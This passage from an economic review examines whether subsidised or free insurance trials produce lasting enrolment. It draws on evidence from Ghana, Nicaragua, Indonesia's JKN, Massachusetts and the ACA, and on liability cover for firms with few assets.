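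The 2021 draft also considers the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people use something more because they have paid for it. During the subsidised year, however, members who had paid did not visit clinics more than those who had not. This test is weak because new members had to wait three months to use their cover, so many had been able to use it only briefly by the seven-month survey. Even so, it is hard to see why a part-payment in 2011 would still make people feel obliged to visit a clinic in 2014.

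There is some evidence for learning from Jiangxi, where farmers who had paid for insurance knew more about payouts than those who had got it free. The evidence from Ghana is weaker. In the 2017 version, the three kinds of help together considerably raised household heads' scores on a quiz about the scheme after seven months, but the gain was gone by three years. It had come mainly from questions about premiums and exemptions, and much less from questions about benefits.

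A simpler possibility is that the partial-subsidy group was ill more often around the time of the last survey. Compared with the no-help group, its members reported 0.29 more sick days over four weeks, while the full-subsidy group reported 0.36 fewer. The survey counted a clinic visit only if it happened during a reported illness, so more illness would mean more recorded visits. Asuming and colleagues suggest that contact with clinics may have made people more aware of their symptoms. But a malaria outbreak in some villages could produce the same figures, and the groups seem to have lived in partly different places, since full-subsidy households were 16 km from the district office on average and partial-subsidy households about 24 km.

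The gap also disappears in the communities that got only the subsidy, where partial subsidies raised the share of people with a recent clinic visit by 8 percentage points and full subsidies raised it by 14. Asuming and colleagues say this check supports their conclusions. It supports their finding that subsidies raised later use of care overall, but contradicts their finding that only partial subsidies did. A sponsor shouldn't choose between partial and full subsidies on this evidence.

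### Market vendors in Managua

In January 2007, Nicaragua's government opened its social security health insurance, previously for formal employees, to informal workers. Thornton, Hatt and colleagues (2009) surveyed about 4,000 uninsured market vendors in Managua that year for *Social Security Health Insurance for the Informal Sector in Nicaragua*. At the end of the survey, each vendor drew a sealed envelope that was empty or held either a brochure or a subsidy for two or six months of cover. Vendors who drew a subsidy were told to sign up either at the social security office or at a microfinance lender, which makes small loans to vendors like these.

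The insurance cost about $18 a month for the first two months and $15 after that, with no charge for treatment. It also covered children under 12. The subsidy was worth about $96, the full price for six months.

About 20% of the vendors enrolled. The six-month subsidy raised enrolment by 33 percentage points for vendors sent to the social security office and by 28 points for those sent to a lender, according to *Extending Health Insurance to the Informal Sector Through Microfinance in Nicaragua*, a summary by the randomised-trial research network J-PAL. The brochure alone lowered enrolment by about 5 points, perhaps because vendors had expected more from the insurance than it offered.

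A year later, fewer than 10% of those who had enrolled were still paying. Even if half the vendors with a six-month subsidy had enrolled, fewer than 5% of vendors with that subsidy would still have been insured, so its lasting effect on enrolment was a few percentage points at most.

Price anchoring is unlikely to be the main reason vendors dropped out, because those who drew an empty envelope and enrolled without a discount all dropped out too. J-PAL points instead to the insurance's limited value. Insured vendors moved to the clinics that the policy covered but didn't seek care more often overall. They spent less on care, but the saving was smaller than the unsubsidised premium, so a vendor who compared the two in an ordinary month would have had good reason to stop paying. That comparison leaves out the value of protection against a very large bill.

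### Why more people stayed in Ghana

**Quality** seems to have been better in Nicaragua, where fewer people stayed insured. Members of the Ghanaian scheme complained of long waits, rude staff and missing medicines, and clinics often charged them unauthorised fees. In Nicaragua, according to *Microinsurance Utilization in Nicaragua* (2011), members could choose between public and private providers, had better access to free prescribed medicines, and waited less. But Nicaraguans without insurance could use free government clinics, so vendors who dropped their insurance could still get care, although the clinics were poorly equipped.

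Price is a much better explanation. Staying insured for a year cost a vendor about $180, roughly 30 times what a Ghanaian adult paid to renew. Insurance did not clearly reduce what Ghanaian households spent on care either, but at $6 a year it didn't need to save them much. The Ghanaian price was low because the government subsidised the scheme itself, and villagers still benefited from that subsidy after the vouchers ended. A sponsor therefore can't use the 17-point effect to predict how many people would stay at a price that covers the insurer's full costs.

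**The effort of renewing** could have favoured retention in either country. A Ghanaian member had to renew once a year, which could mean a long trip to the district office. A Nicaraguan vendor had to decide every month whether to keep paying. Paying also became less convenient in October 2007, when the social security institute ended its contracts with the three lenders. This change can't explain much of the drop-out, since vendors could pay at most banks and retention was no better among those who had signed up at a lender.

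**The length of follow-up** makes the contrast sharper. The Nicaraguan survey took place only about six months after the longest subsidies ended, while the Ghanaians had much longer to drop their insurance. The measures differ slightly, because the Ghanaian figure includes people who left and came back. The Ghanaian trial also provided a full year of cover, compared with two or six months in Nicaragua, so people had more time to use it.

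Two trials are too few to separate these explanations properly, and other experiments have not settled the matter. Asuming and colleagues cite a study by Chemin (2018) in which a one-off subsidy raised health insurance enrolment only briefly.

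## Indonesia's national health insurance: a free year under a weakly enforced mandate

Indonesia, like Ghana, requires everyone to have health insurance but has done little to enforce this. In 2015, a year after the national scheme began, researchers working with the government offered some uninsured families a free or half-price year of cover. Banerjee, Finkelstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenges of Universal Health Insurance in Developing Countries*, used the scheme's records to follow 5,996 households for 20 months. Unlike the Ghanaian surveys, these records show every monthly premium and claim, so the researchers could see when families joined and when they stopped paying.

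### A legal duty that nobody enforced

The scheme, Jaminan Kesehatan Nasional (JKN), began in January 2014. The state pays the premiums of the poor, and formal workers and their employers contribute through the tax system. Informal workers who are not poor, who together with their families make up about 30% of the population, must register and pay a monthly premium. After a year, fewer than 20% of this group had joined, and the claims of those who had joined came to 6.45 times their premiums.

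The Government of Indonesia's *PP No. 86 Tahun 2013* (2013) lets the state issue written warnings and fines to people who do not register, and refuse them certain public services, such as driving licences and passports. Banerjee and colleagues report, however, that households that did not register faced no penalty in practice. The United States could fine uninsured people through their tax returns, but most Indonesian informal workers are outside the tax system.

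Most families also saved money by ignoring the law. Basic cover cost Rp 25,500 (about $2) per person a month, or roughly Rp 100,000 for a family of four. According to an earlier draft, Banerjee, Finkelstein and colleagues' *Subsidies and the Dynamics of Selection* (2020), only 12% of uninsured families in this group spent more on care in a year than premiums would have cost. The cover was mainly useful for rare, very large bills. The median family's medical spending equalled 0.4% of its other spending, but for one family in a hundred it was 36% or more.

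The only financial penalty fell on people who had joined and then stopped paying. To get their cover back, they had to pay up to six months of missed premiums. If they claimed for a hospital stay within 45 days of regaining cover, they also owed 2.5% of the bill for each month their cover had lapsed, up to 12 months. A family that had never joined owed nothing, so registering and then lapsing was riskier than never registering.

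### Three offers

The households lived in Medan and Bandung, two of Indonesia's largest cities. All of them were uninsured, worked informally and were not officially poor. After a short survey about the family's health, a lottery decided what each household would get:

- Some households could have a free year of cover and others a half-price year, provided they signed up within two weeks. The rest had to pay the full premium.
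- Half the households could register online at home with a fieldworker's help. The others had to use the website alone or travel to an insurance office.
- Some households got extra information. In Medan, this covered the cost of treating a heart attack and common chronic illnesses. In Bandung, fieldworkers told some households about a new two-week wait before members could claim. They reminded others that insurance was compulsory, and said the government might soon require proof of it to renew passports and driving licences.

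None of the information had a detectable effect on enrolment. The reminder about the law had an estimated effect of 0.4 percentage points, and the researchers could rule out an effect above 2.5 points. Telling people that the state might enforce a law is much weaker than enforcing it, but a government shouldn't expect publicity about an unenforced mandate to achieve much.

### Uptake during and after the free year

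Without a subsidy or help at home, 7.8% of households registered within a year. The full subsidy raised this by 18.6 percentage points, the half subsidy by 10 and help at home by 3.5. About a tenth of the early gain came from households that would have joined later in the year anyway.

Registering did not guarantee cover, because a family also had to pay each month. The table, based on the 2020 draft, shows the percentage of all households with cover. The subsidies lasted 12 months.

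| Offer | Covered for at least one month in the first year | Covered in month 15 | Covered in month 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full subsidy | 27.7 | 9.9 | 10.6 |
| Half subsidy | 17.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| No subsidy | 6.3 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

The full subsidy still had an effect of 4.6 percentage points in month 15 and 3.9 in month 20, and both figures are very unlikely to be due to chance. The half subsidy had an effect of about 2 points in month 15 and an undetectable one by month 20. The gaps narrowed because families without a subsidy kept joining. The published figures stop at month 20, eight months after the free year ended, so the effect of the full subsidy may also have disappeared later.

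The groups rank in almost the opposite order on retention. Among households covered at some point in the first year, about 34% of the full-subsidy group still had cover in month 15, compared with 37% of the half-subsidy group and 60% of those who paid full price throughout. The comparison slightly favours the unsubsidised group, because many of its families joined later in the year and had less time to lapse.

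Banerjee and colleagues think an experience effect explains why some families stayed. Habit alone can't explain it, because families had to pay every month to stay insured. In the full-subsidy group, 61% of the families that stayed had made a claim during the first year, compared with 41% of those that left. But families that claim may also expect to need care again, and the Indonesian experiment has no equivalent of the payout-threshold test in Jiangxi to separate the two explanations.

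Two other explanations are possible. Some families may have kept paying because they would owe arrears if they stopped and later rejoined. Families may also have stayed insured because they had already got through registration, which was a considerable nuisance. The results for help with registration at home count somewhat against this second explanation. Help raised the share of households covered at some point in the first year from 11.7% to 14.0%, but only 6.9% were covered in month 15, with or without it. This evidence is weak because the initial gain was small.

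### Joining when someone falls ill

A family could join JKN at any time of year. The government wanted to stop people from waiting until they were ill to enrol, but constitutional rulings barred it from limiting enrolment to a fixed period, so it introduced the two-week wait in September 2015 instead. The wait stops people from getting cover for immediate treatment after an accident, but they can still enrol two weeks before a planned operation.

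Suppose a family of four learns that one of them needs an operation costing Rp 10 million. The family joins, pays Rp 100,000 a month for three months and then leaves. Eight months later, one of them needs another operation at the same price. Rejoining costs Rp 600,000 in missed premiums and a Rp 2 million penalty, together about a quarter of the bill. The penalty is capped at 30% of the hospital bill, so a family facing a large bill would still gain by rejoining.

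This strategic timing differs from the adverse selection in the five-group example, where some firms were always riskier than others. Families with identical health can all time their purchases, each buying cover only in the months when its medical costs are high. An insurer could therefore know every family's average risk and still lose money.

The payment records fit this pattern. Of the unsubsidised families that enrolled, a quarter had stopped paying within three months and nearly half within a year. The unsubsidised families made more claims than the full-subsidy families in their first few months, though the difference then shrank, and their hospital stays tended to cost more. Families offered a subsidy had a good reason not to wait until someone fell ill, because the offer expired after two weeks.

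It is less clear whether families with large hospital bills were more likely to drop out. In the 2020 draft, 25% of the unsubsidised families that dropped out had claimed for a hospital stay, compared with 14% of those that stayed, but this difference could be due to chance. The families that stayed made about twice as many claims overall, mostly for outpatient care. Some families seem to have bought cover for an emergency, while others kept it because they used it regularly.

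### Cheaper members

The next table compares claims in the 12 months after enrolment among the 749 households that enrolled and had at least one month of cover in the first year.

| | Full subsidy | Half subsidy | No subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made any claim | 48% | 51% | 62% |
| Claimed for a chronic illness | 17% | 23% | 27% |
| Average number of claims | 3.6 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Average days to first claim | 232 | 214 | 176 |
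| Value of hospital claims (no subsidy = 100) | 60 | 115 | 100 |

The full subsidy attracted families that claimed less, although the difference is significant only at the 10% level for chronic illness and the value of hospital claims. These families had also reported better health before the lottery. The table probably understates the difference, because many unsubsidised families had cover for only part of the 12 months and so had less time to claim. Half-subsidy families had also reported better health, but their claims did not differ reliably from those of unsubsidised families.

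When the free year ended, families that had claimed less were more likely to leave. The full-subsidy families that stayed had made an average of 5.7 claims in the first year, compared with 2.6 for those that left. This adverse selection in retention undid part of the improvement that the subsidy had brought. The full-subsidy families that stayed still look cheaper to insure than the unsubsidised families that stayed, which had made an average of 7.8 claims, but this difference is not statistically significant.

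### What the free year cost the government

Banerjee and colleagues calculate the government's net cost as hospital claims plus fixed payments to clinics, minus the premiums that families themselves paid. Costs in the table are in thousands of rupiah.

| Period and offer | Months of cover per household in the group | Net monthly cost per household in the group | Net cost per month of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
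| First year, full subsidy | 2.89 | 11.9 | 50 |
| First year, half subsidy | 1.10 | 15.2 | 170 |
| First year, no subsidy | 0.32 | 3.2 | 125 |
| Months 13–20, full subsidy | 0.95 | 5.1 | 47 |
| Months 13–20, half subsidy | 0.59 | 8.9 | 135 |
| Months 13–20, no subsidy | 0.45 | 5.6 | 101 |

In the first year, a month of cover cost the government less than half as much in the full-subsidy group as in the no-subsidy group. The full-subsidy families paid almost nothing, but their enrolled members were healthier, which saved the government more than it lost in premiums. After the subsidy ended, the full-subsidy group had about twice as much cover as the no-subsidy group for about the same total cost.

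The published article says that the full subsidy expanded cover in both periods "at no higher cost to the government". This is too generous for the first year, when the estimated total cost was almost four times as high as in the no-subsidy group. The difference was not statistically significant because hospital costs vary so much between families. Over both periods, the government spent about Rp 184,000 per household in the full-subsidy group and Rp 83,000 in the no-subsidy group. It paid a little over twice as much for five times as many months of cover, which is still a good result.

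The lasting gain looks less impressive given its cost. Offering a free year added about Rp 105,000 in first-year costs per household offered it, and 3.9 in every 100 of these households had cover in month 20 because of the offer. That comes to about Rp 2.7 million, or $200, for each extra household still insured, roughly 26 months of premiums for a family of four. The money also paid for a year of cover for many other families.

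Hospital claims in the full-subsidy group also rose when the subsidy stopped, from about Rp 31,000 per month of cover to Rp 93,000. Much of this rise probably happened because families that rarely claimed left, though those that stayed may also have started using their cover more. A private insurer might have raised the premium, as in the five-group example, but in Indonesia the government set the premium and covered the loss.

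The government was also both sponsor and insurer, so when it gave a healthy family free cover, it lost only the premium the family might otherwise have paid. A sponsor buying the same policy from a private insurer would have to pay the full premium for every family that accepted, including those that never claimed.

### Families that tried to register and failed

With a free year and help at home, 56% of households tried to register within eight weeks, but only 26% succeeded. With help but no subsidy, 18% tried and 4% succeeded. Almost everyone who took a subsidy voucher to an insurance office registered, because officials there could override the computer system.

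Of the 560 failed attempts to enrol at home for which fieldworkers recorded a reason, 84% involved the family card, an official list of a household's members. JKN requires the whole family to join, so that families can't insure only their sickest member. The website took the list from the civil registry, which was often out of date, and correcting it required at least one trip to another government office. In 80 cases, the system showed, rightly or wrongly, that the family already had insurance. The whole-family rule, meant to prevent adverse selection, thus kept out many willing families, probably including some of the healthier ones the free year had attracted.

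If the government had fined uninsured households at the time, it would have fined many that had tried to obey the law. A mandate needs a working registration system before it can be enforced. However, the 56% may overstate how many families were determined to join, since an attempt at home meant only accepting the fieldworker's help and starting the process, which took much less effort than going to an office.

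### Enforcement and arrears since 2022

In January 2022, the president ordered officials to require active JKN membership for a range of public services, including land sales and driving licences. The Jakarta Post's *Govt accused of overreach with JKN rules* (2022) reports that critics wanted the government to improve the scheme's management first. In Ombudsman RI's *Ombudsman Anggap Sanksi Penunggak Iuran BPJS Maladministrasi* (2019), a consumer group objects to a similar 2019 plan, arguing that the right sanction for unpaid premiums is to refuse health care, since driving licences have nothing to do with insurance. But a family without insurance already lacks insured care, so refusing it would add no penalty for staying out.

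Indonesia's state audit office, BPK (2025), credits the 2022 order with raising membership from 86% of the population to 98%. This is weak evidence that enforcement worked, because BPK did not compare the rise with what would have happened without the order, and membership includes people who have stopped paying.

By the end of 2025, 98.1% of the population had registered for national health insurance but only 81.0% had active cover, according to *Laporan Monitoring Program Jaminan Kesehatan Nasional Kuartal IV Tahun 2025* by the National Social Security Council (DJSN), which monitors the scheme. Among informal members who pay for themselves, 17.6 million were active and 13.7 million, about 44% of the two groups combined, had lost their cover because of arrears. In a 2024 study by BPJS Kesehatan, the public insurer, 56% of lapsed members said they couldn't afford the premium and another 15%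 had irregular incomes.

Penalties seem to have remained rare. Earlier in 2025, DJSN reported that the authorities still did little to impose the law's sanctions. Active membership grew by 10.9 million that year, but local governments accounted for 8.2 million of that growth by paying people's premiums. DJSN warns that this continuing subsidy depends on local budgets.

The government has also been making it easier for people with arrears to return. The Jakarta Post's *JKN overhaul faces persistent healthcare hurdles in 2026* (2026) describes a plan to cancel the debts of former self-paying members who became poor and now have state-paid cover. In February 2026, the government was drafting a broader write-off for self-paying members with basic cover, according to the Indonesian National Police's *Government Drafts Presidential Decree to Wipe BPJS Class 3 Debts* (2026). Since June, members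 have been able to repay arrears in weekly or daily instalments, according to RRI's *BPJS Kesehatan Eases Membership Reactivation Through Rehab 3.0* (2026). Cancelling debts removes an obstacle to rejoining, but if families come to expect it, they have less reason to keep paying while they are healthy.

The experiment can't show how many families would have joined or stayed under strict enforcement, because all of them lived under the same unenforced mandate. Enforcement would matter most for the 44% of households that did not try to register when a fieldworker offered a free year of cover and help with the form. The researchers have no claims data for these families. The full subsidy brought in members who cost less to insure than those who joined at full price, so the families who turned it down might cost even less. Some may also have turned it down because they expected poor care, and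 making them pay could help the scheme's finances without improving their health.

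## US health insurance: a penalty removed and a subsidy reduced

Unlike Indonesia, Massachusetts enforced its health insurance mandate, collecting fines through residents' tax returns. The federal government copied much of the Massachusetts system in 2014. It later cut the penalty for being uninsured to zero from 2019 and let a large increase in subsidies expire at the end of 2025.

### Massachusetts enforces a mandate

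Since 1996, all but the smallest Massachusetts insurers have had to accept anyone who applies for individual cover, and to charge people of the same age the same price for the same plan. These rules protect sick people from very high prices. They also put insurers in much the same position as the insurer in the five-group example.

A 2006 reform kept the rules and added a mandate. Residents who couldn't prove they were insured when they filed their taxes paid a penalty of up to half the price of the cheapest plan on the state's new exchange, a marketplace for insurance plans. In 2012 the penalty was $1,260 a year for someone aged 27 or over who earned more than three times the poverty line.

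Hackmann, Kolstad and Kowalski (2015), in *Adverse Selection and an Individual Mandate*, studied people who had to buy their own insurance and earned too much for a subsidy. They compared changes in this market with those in 34 other states. Maine, Vermont and North Dakota make up about 64% of the comparison because their earlier trends matched most closely.

| | Before the reform | Effect of the reform | 95% confidence interval |
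|---|---|---|---|
| Share with insurance | 70% | +26.5 points | +17.5 to +36.2 points |
| Average yearly claims | $5,270 | −8% | −13% to −2.5% |
| Average yearly premium | $5,871 | −21% | −25% to −16% |

Average claims fell because the newcomers were cheaper to insure than existing members. Of every 100 people in this market, about 70 had insurance before the reform, with average claims of $5,270. Afterwards about 97 had insurance, with average claims of roughly $4,830. The newcomers' claims must therefore have averaged about $3,700, 30% less than the original members'.

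Premiums fell by about $1,200 and claims by only $440, so healthier customers explain only part of the saving. In an earlier draft with the same title, Hackmann, Kolstad and Kowalski (2013) suggest that insurers cut their margins because the exchange made plans easier to compare and a new rule required them to price individual and small-employer cover in the same way. A mandate without these changes would probably have lowered premiums by less. The draft also estimated that coverage rose by 19 points and claims fell by 12%, which differs from the later estimates, so the exact figures depend considerably on the method.

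It is less certain that the newcomers valued their insurance at more than it cost to provide. Those who valued it most would have paid just under the old premium of $5,871. Those who valued it least paid about $4,650, but partly to avoid a penalty that Hackmann and colleagues put at $1,250, so the cover was worth only about $3,400 to them. If valuations were spread evenly between $3,400 and $5,871, the average newcomer valued cover at about $4,600, well above the $3,700 it cost to provide. If most valuations were near the bottom of that range, the cover cost more than it was worth to them. Hackmann and colleagues' bounds for the overall gain run from slightly below zero to more than twice their central estimate.

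These figures measure the effect of the whole reform. Evidence on the mandate itself comes from people with lower incomes, who could already buy subsidised cover before the penalty took full effect. In a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *The individual mandate*, Chandra, Gruber and McKnight describe an "enormous increase" in healthy enrollees when the mandate became fully effective at the end of 2007. Enrolment of people with chronic illnesses rose far less. After the reform, it became less common in the unsubsidised market to buy cover for only a short time, as some Indonesian families did when they needed an operation.

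### What low-income buyers would pay

The subsidy for poorer residents of Massachusetts shrank in steps as income rose, so someone just above a step paid a noticeably higher premium than someone with almost the same income just below it. Finkelstein, Hendren and Shepard (2019), in *Subsidizing Health Insurance for Low-Income Adults*, used these steps to measure how demand and claims changed with the price. This comparison is close to an experiment, though it measures only how people with incomes near the steps respond.

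About 25% of the eligible population dropped their cover for each $40 rise in the monthly premium, according to *Subsidizing health insurance for low-income adults*, Microeconomic Insights' summary of the study. Those who left had lower claims than those who stayed, so the average cost per remaining member rose as the subsidy shrank.

Suppose the average member costs the insurer $400 a month. By these estimates, at most half of the eligible population would buy cover at a premium of $100. Even at $40, at least 20% would stay uninsured.

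Demand is this low because people valued cover at less than half their own expected claims, at least among the 70% of the population whose demand Finkelstein and colleagues could observe. In the five-group example, every firm valued cover at more than its expected loss. The difference is probably partly because uninsured people who fall ill often get care they never fully pay for, so hospitals receive part of the benefit of insuring them. The judgment-proof heater shop has a similar reason to go without liability cover. Few such buyers would pay the full price after a subsidised trial, even if they understood the policy perfectly.

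The estimates also come from a state that was enforcing a mandate. In 2012 the penalty for people with incomes between one and a half and three times the poverty line was $19 to $58 a month. Without it, probably even fewer of them would have bought cover.

### The federal penalty falls to zero

The Affordable Care Act (ACA) introduced similar rules across the country in 2014. Insurers had to accept all applicants and could not charge sick people more. Many buyers got a tax credit towards the premium. People without insurance owed a penalty with their federal taxes, though many were exempt. Once fully phased in, the penalty was the larger of 2.5% of household income and a flat amount of up to $2,085 per family.

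In December 2017, Congress cut the penalty to zero, starting in 2019. The legal duty to have insurance remained, but in most of the country it was no longer enforced. Massachusetts still had its own mandate, and New Jersey passed one in May 2018, according to the Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation.

Researchers disagreed about how many people the penalty had kept insured. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, McDonough (2017) contrasted two of their findings. Eibner and Saltzman, of the research organisation RAND, used a simulation to estimate that enrolment in the individual market would be 20% lower without the mandate, and 27% lower among young adults. Frean and colleagues looked at actual coverage in 2014 and 2015, when the government was still phasing in the penalty, and found only small and inconsistent effects.

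A third estimate falls between them. According to *Is the ACA's Individual Mandate Helpful or Harmful?*, which uses data from California and Washington, a $100 rise in every plan's yearly premium would cut exchange enrolment by 2%. If losing a $700 penalty had the same effect as a $700 price rise, enrolment would fall by about 14%. This is only a rough guide, because buyers in the two states did not respond to the mandate as standard theory predicts.

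The penalty probably led some people to get insured. Among people with incomes too high for a subsidy, the uninsured share fell by 1.2 or 2.0 percentage points between 2013 and 2016, depending on the survey. The penalty also seems to have kept healthier people insured. Fung and colleagues asked Californians who had bought individual cover for 2017 whether they would have bought it without a penalty. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that younger people and those without chronic conditions were more likely to say no. The question was hypothetical, though, and people who say they would go without cover don't always do so.

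In 2018 the Commonwealth Fund expected premiums to rise and some insurers to leave the market. But exchange sign-ups fell only from about 11.8 million for 2018 to 11.4 million for 2019, and average premiums hardly changed. The penalty may still have mattered. Insurers had already raised their 2018 prices sharply, partly because they doubted that the government would keep enforcing the mandate, so some of the effect of removing the penalty may have come before 2019.

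### Why the market did not unravel

The federal tax credit rises with premiums. The government sets the share of income that a household must pay for a benchmark plan and covers the rest. Suppose a buyer earns $30,000 and has to pay 6% of it, or $1,800 a year. If the benchmark plan costs $6,000, the credit is $4,200. If healthy people then drop their coverage and the premium rises to $7,000, the credit rises to $5,200 and the buyer still pays $1,800.

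In the five-group example, D and E left when the subsidy ended, the price rose, and then C left. If the government had instead promised that no firm would pay more than $18,000, all five groups would have stayed, whatever the insurer charged. A credit linked to premiums works the same way. Healthy people who valued cover at less than $1,800 might still leave when the penalty disappeared, but their departure would not push out the next-healthiest subsidised buyers.

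The government and buyers whose incomes are too high for a credit pay for the worse risk pool. The credit does not bring back people who have left. A fixed subsidy of $4,200 would have limited the government's costs, but the buyer in the example would have had to pay $2,800 after the price rise.

### The larger credits expire

In 2021, Congress temporarily raised the tax credits and extended them to people earning more than four times the poverty line. Enrolment reached a record in 2025, and both changes expired at the end of that year. Most buyers could still get the original credit but had to pay a larger share of their income for insurance. People earning more than four times the poverty line lost the whole credit. They also had to pay for insurers' price rises, which averaged 26% according to an estimate by KFF, a health policy research organisation, cited in Wakely's *Who Paid and Who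 Stayed* (2026).

People who sign up for a plan are not covered until they pay the first premium. In most recent years nearly everyone who signed up did pay, so the number of sign-ups was close to the number of people covered, but the gap was much larger in 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | about 24 million | 23.0 million | −5% |
| People with paid cover | 22.1 million | 19.2 million (February) | −13% |

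The 2026 sign-up figures come from the *Marketplace 2026 Open Enrollment Period Report* by CMS, the federal agency that oversees the exchanges. The figures for paid cover come from federal data released in June and reported in KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million*. Almost 4 million sign-ups had not become paid cover by February, compared with about 2 million the year before.

Even the February enrolment count may be too high, because subsidised members who have started paying get 90 days to catch up on a missed premium. Wakely, an actuarial consulting firm, warns that early counts can change a lot after April. *Who Paid, and Who Stayed?*, a summary of Wakely's report by Anderson, Chin and Cohen, estimates that enrolment will fall by 17% to 26% in 2026, based on data covering 80% of the individual market, including plans sold outside the exchanges. KFF's *What We Know So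 Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment* (2026) projects average monthly paid enrolment on the exchanges of about 17.5 million, roughly a fifth below the 2025 figure. In January, Healthcare Dive reported that congressional forecasters expected a fall of 26%. Of these falls, only the 13% in February has been measured.

The totals overstate retention because 3.4 million of the 2026 sign-ups were new customers. If they paid at the same rate as returning customers, about 16.4 million of the people with paid cover in February had also been insured through the exchanges in 2025. That is about 74% of the 22.1 million. Many people leave every year because they get a job with insurance or reach the age for Medicare, the public scheme for older Americans, so the loss of the larger credits explains only some of the departures.

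Some of those who stayed bought less cover. The average deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts to contribute, rose by about $1,000 per person in 2026, according to KFF. Much of the increase probably came from people switching to cheaper plans, although insurers can also raise the deductible on an existing plan. Their switching would fit Rothschild and Stiglitz's model if they were mostly low-risk.

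It is harder to establish who left. Premium payments rose most sharply for people above four times the poverty line, so they had the strongest reason to leave. The headline federal counts give only the number of members, not the age, income or health of those who dropped out. Anderson and colleagues forecast that the remaining members will cost more to insure, which fits the evidence from Massachusetts. Insurers won't have a full year of claims to check this against until after 2026 ends.

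There is also some dispute about the cause. The Trump administration attributes the fall to its efforts against fraud, and KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) lists tighter eligibility and enrolment rules among the changes that coincided with the lapse of the credits. Differences between states suggest that price played a large part. According to KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?*, paid enrolment fell by 15% in states that use the federal exchange and by 6% in those that run their own. It fell in every state except New Mexico, which had replaced the lost federal credits with its own money.

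Paid enrolment in February was still far above the early 2021 level of about 11 million, although the credits had returned to roughly the earlier formula. This looks like a large, lasting effect, but there is no comparison group to confirm it. Millions of people lost Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, after pandemic protections ended in 2023, and many of them moved to the exchanges. Some members may also have stayed enrolled without much thought.

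The effect of the subsidy cut will be no easier to isolate in 2027. Enrolment for that year opened on 1 November with higher premium payments, new eligibility requirements for some groups and more state efforts to offset the cost, according to KFF's *9 Things to Watch for the 2027 ACA Open Enrollment Period* (2026).

### Staying by default

More than four in ten sign-ups for 2025 were automatic renewals, according to KFF's *ACA Sign-Ups Are Down by Over a Million People*. The exchange re-enrols existing members in the same plan or a similar one unless they act, so someone can be counted as a sign-up without having looked at the new price. They then have to decide whether to pay when the first bill arrives.

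Massachusetts publishes paid enrolment figures often enough to show this. ACA Signups, a website that tracks enrolment, reports that sign-ups there rose by 3.7% for 2026, and paid enrolment in January was 8.5% higher than a year earlier. By April it was 4.3% lower. A sponsor that measured retention in the first month after a subsidy ended could badly overestimate how many people intended to stay.

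Experience of the cover can't explain renewals of this kind. Earlier policies in Massachusetts show how large the effect of a default can be. Before the ACA, the state automatically enrolled some people who qualified for free insurance but had not chosen a plan. When it later stopped, people in this position had to choose a plan to get the insurance, which was still free. Shepard and Wagner (2022), in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, found that this extra step reduced enrolment by 33% and mainly kept out people who were young, healthy or poor.

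In *Reducing Ordeals through Automatic Enrollment* (2023), an earlier version of the study, Shepard and Wagner calculated that the step, which involved no payment, had the same effect as charging members $470 more a year, or about $39 a month.

Shepard and Wagner argue that such hurdles are a bad way to decide who gets insurance, though governments sometimes defend them on the grounds that people who really want a benefit will make the effort. Suppose a healthy person values a plan at $60 a month and would cost the insurer $50, while a sick person values it at $500 and would cost $600. A tiresome form keeps out the healthy person and lets in the sick one, even though only the healthy person's cover is worth more than it costs. The people who value insurance least also tend to be the cheapest to insure, so excluding them saves little money and raises the average cost per insured person.

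Massachusetts used a similar default for people who stopped paying, moving them into a free plan if one was available. They stayed in it until they cancelled or lost eligibility. McIntyre, Shepard and Wagner (2021), in *Can Automatic Retention Improve Health Insurance Market Outcomes?*, found that this policy switched 14% of members each year and that the people it kept were disproportionately healthy and cheap to insure. In the Indonesian trial, families that claimed little tended to leave when they had to start paying. The Massachusetts default kept many such people insured, but only because somebody else paid the whole premium.

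Reminders are a milder way to counter inertia, and they can work even when the buyer has to pay. Domurat, Menashe and Yin, in *The Role of Behavioral Frictions in Health Insurance Marketplace Enrollment and Risk*, varied the letters that 87,000 households in California received about the state's exchange. A reminder of the deadline raised enrolment by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of about 8%. The letters also lowered average spending risk among enrollees by 5.1%, because the people they brought in were healthier. Letters raise enrolment much less than automatic enrolment does, but they cost very little, and the people who responded had actively decided to buy.

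## Compulsory liability cover for drivers, nuclear plants and polluters

Much of the benefit of liability cover goes to the victim, so a judgment-proof firm, like the heater shop, has less reason to buy it. How much less depends on the size of the firm's assets, which also helps determine whether a subsidised trial can permanently change its decision.

### Why a firm with few assets turns down a fair price

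Suppose a firm with assets of $2 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, and an insurer with no running costs would charge that much for full cover. But the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss without insurance is only $20,000 a year. The other $80,000 of the premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on the victims.

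Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that a firm that cares only about its average result never buys liability cover if its assets are smaller than the harm it might cause. A cautious firm buys full cover if its assets are above a certain level and none if they are below it.

The table applies this to five firms that differ only in their assets. Each faces a 1% risk and a fair premium of $100,000. The last column assumes that the firm is moderately cautious (technically, that its utility is the square root of its wealth).

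| Firm's assets | Its own expected loss per year | Most a cautious firm would pay for full cover |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10,000 | $19,900 |
| $2 million | $20,000 | $39,800 |
| $4 million | $40,000 | $79,600 |
| $8 million | $80,000 | $159,200 |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $199,000 |

With this much caution, firms with less than about $5 million stay out of a voluntary pool, and their victims are the least likely to get paid.

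An 80% subsidy cuts the premium to $20,000, which closes the gap for the $2 million firm even if it isn't cautious at all. A cautious firm needs a subsidy of just over 60%. When the subsidy ends, the premium goes back to $100,000 and the gap returns. The firm may have learned that the insurer pays promptly and gives good advice, but to close the gap, these benefits would have to be worth about $60,000 a year to the cautious firm and $80,000 to the one that isn't cautious.

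The firm also wouldn't buy cover if it learned that the risk was higher than it had thought, provided the insurer learned this too. If the chance of an accident is 2%, the firm's own expected loss doubles to $40,000, but the fair premium also doubles, to $200,000. If the insurer didn't notice and kept charging $100,000, an incautious firm would buy only when its chance of an accident was above 5%.

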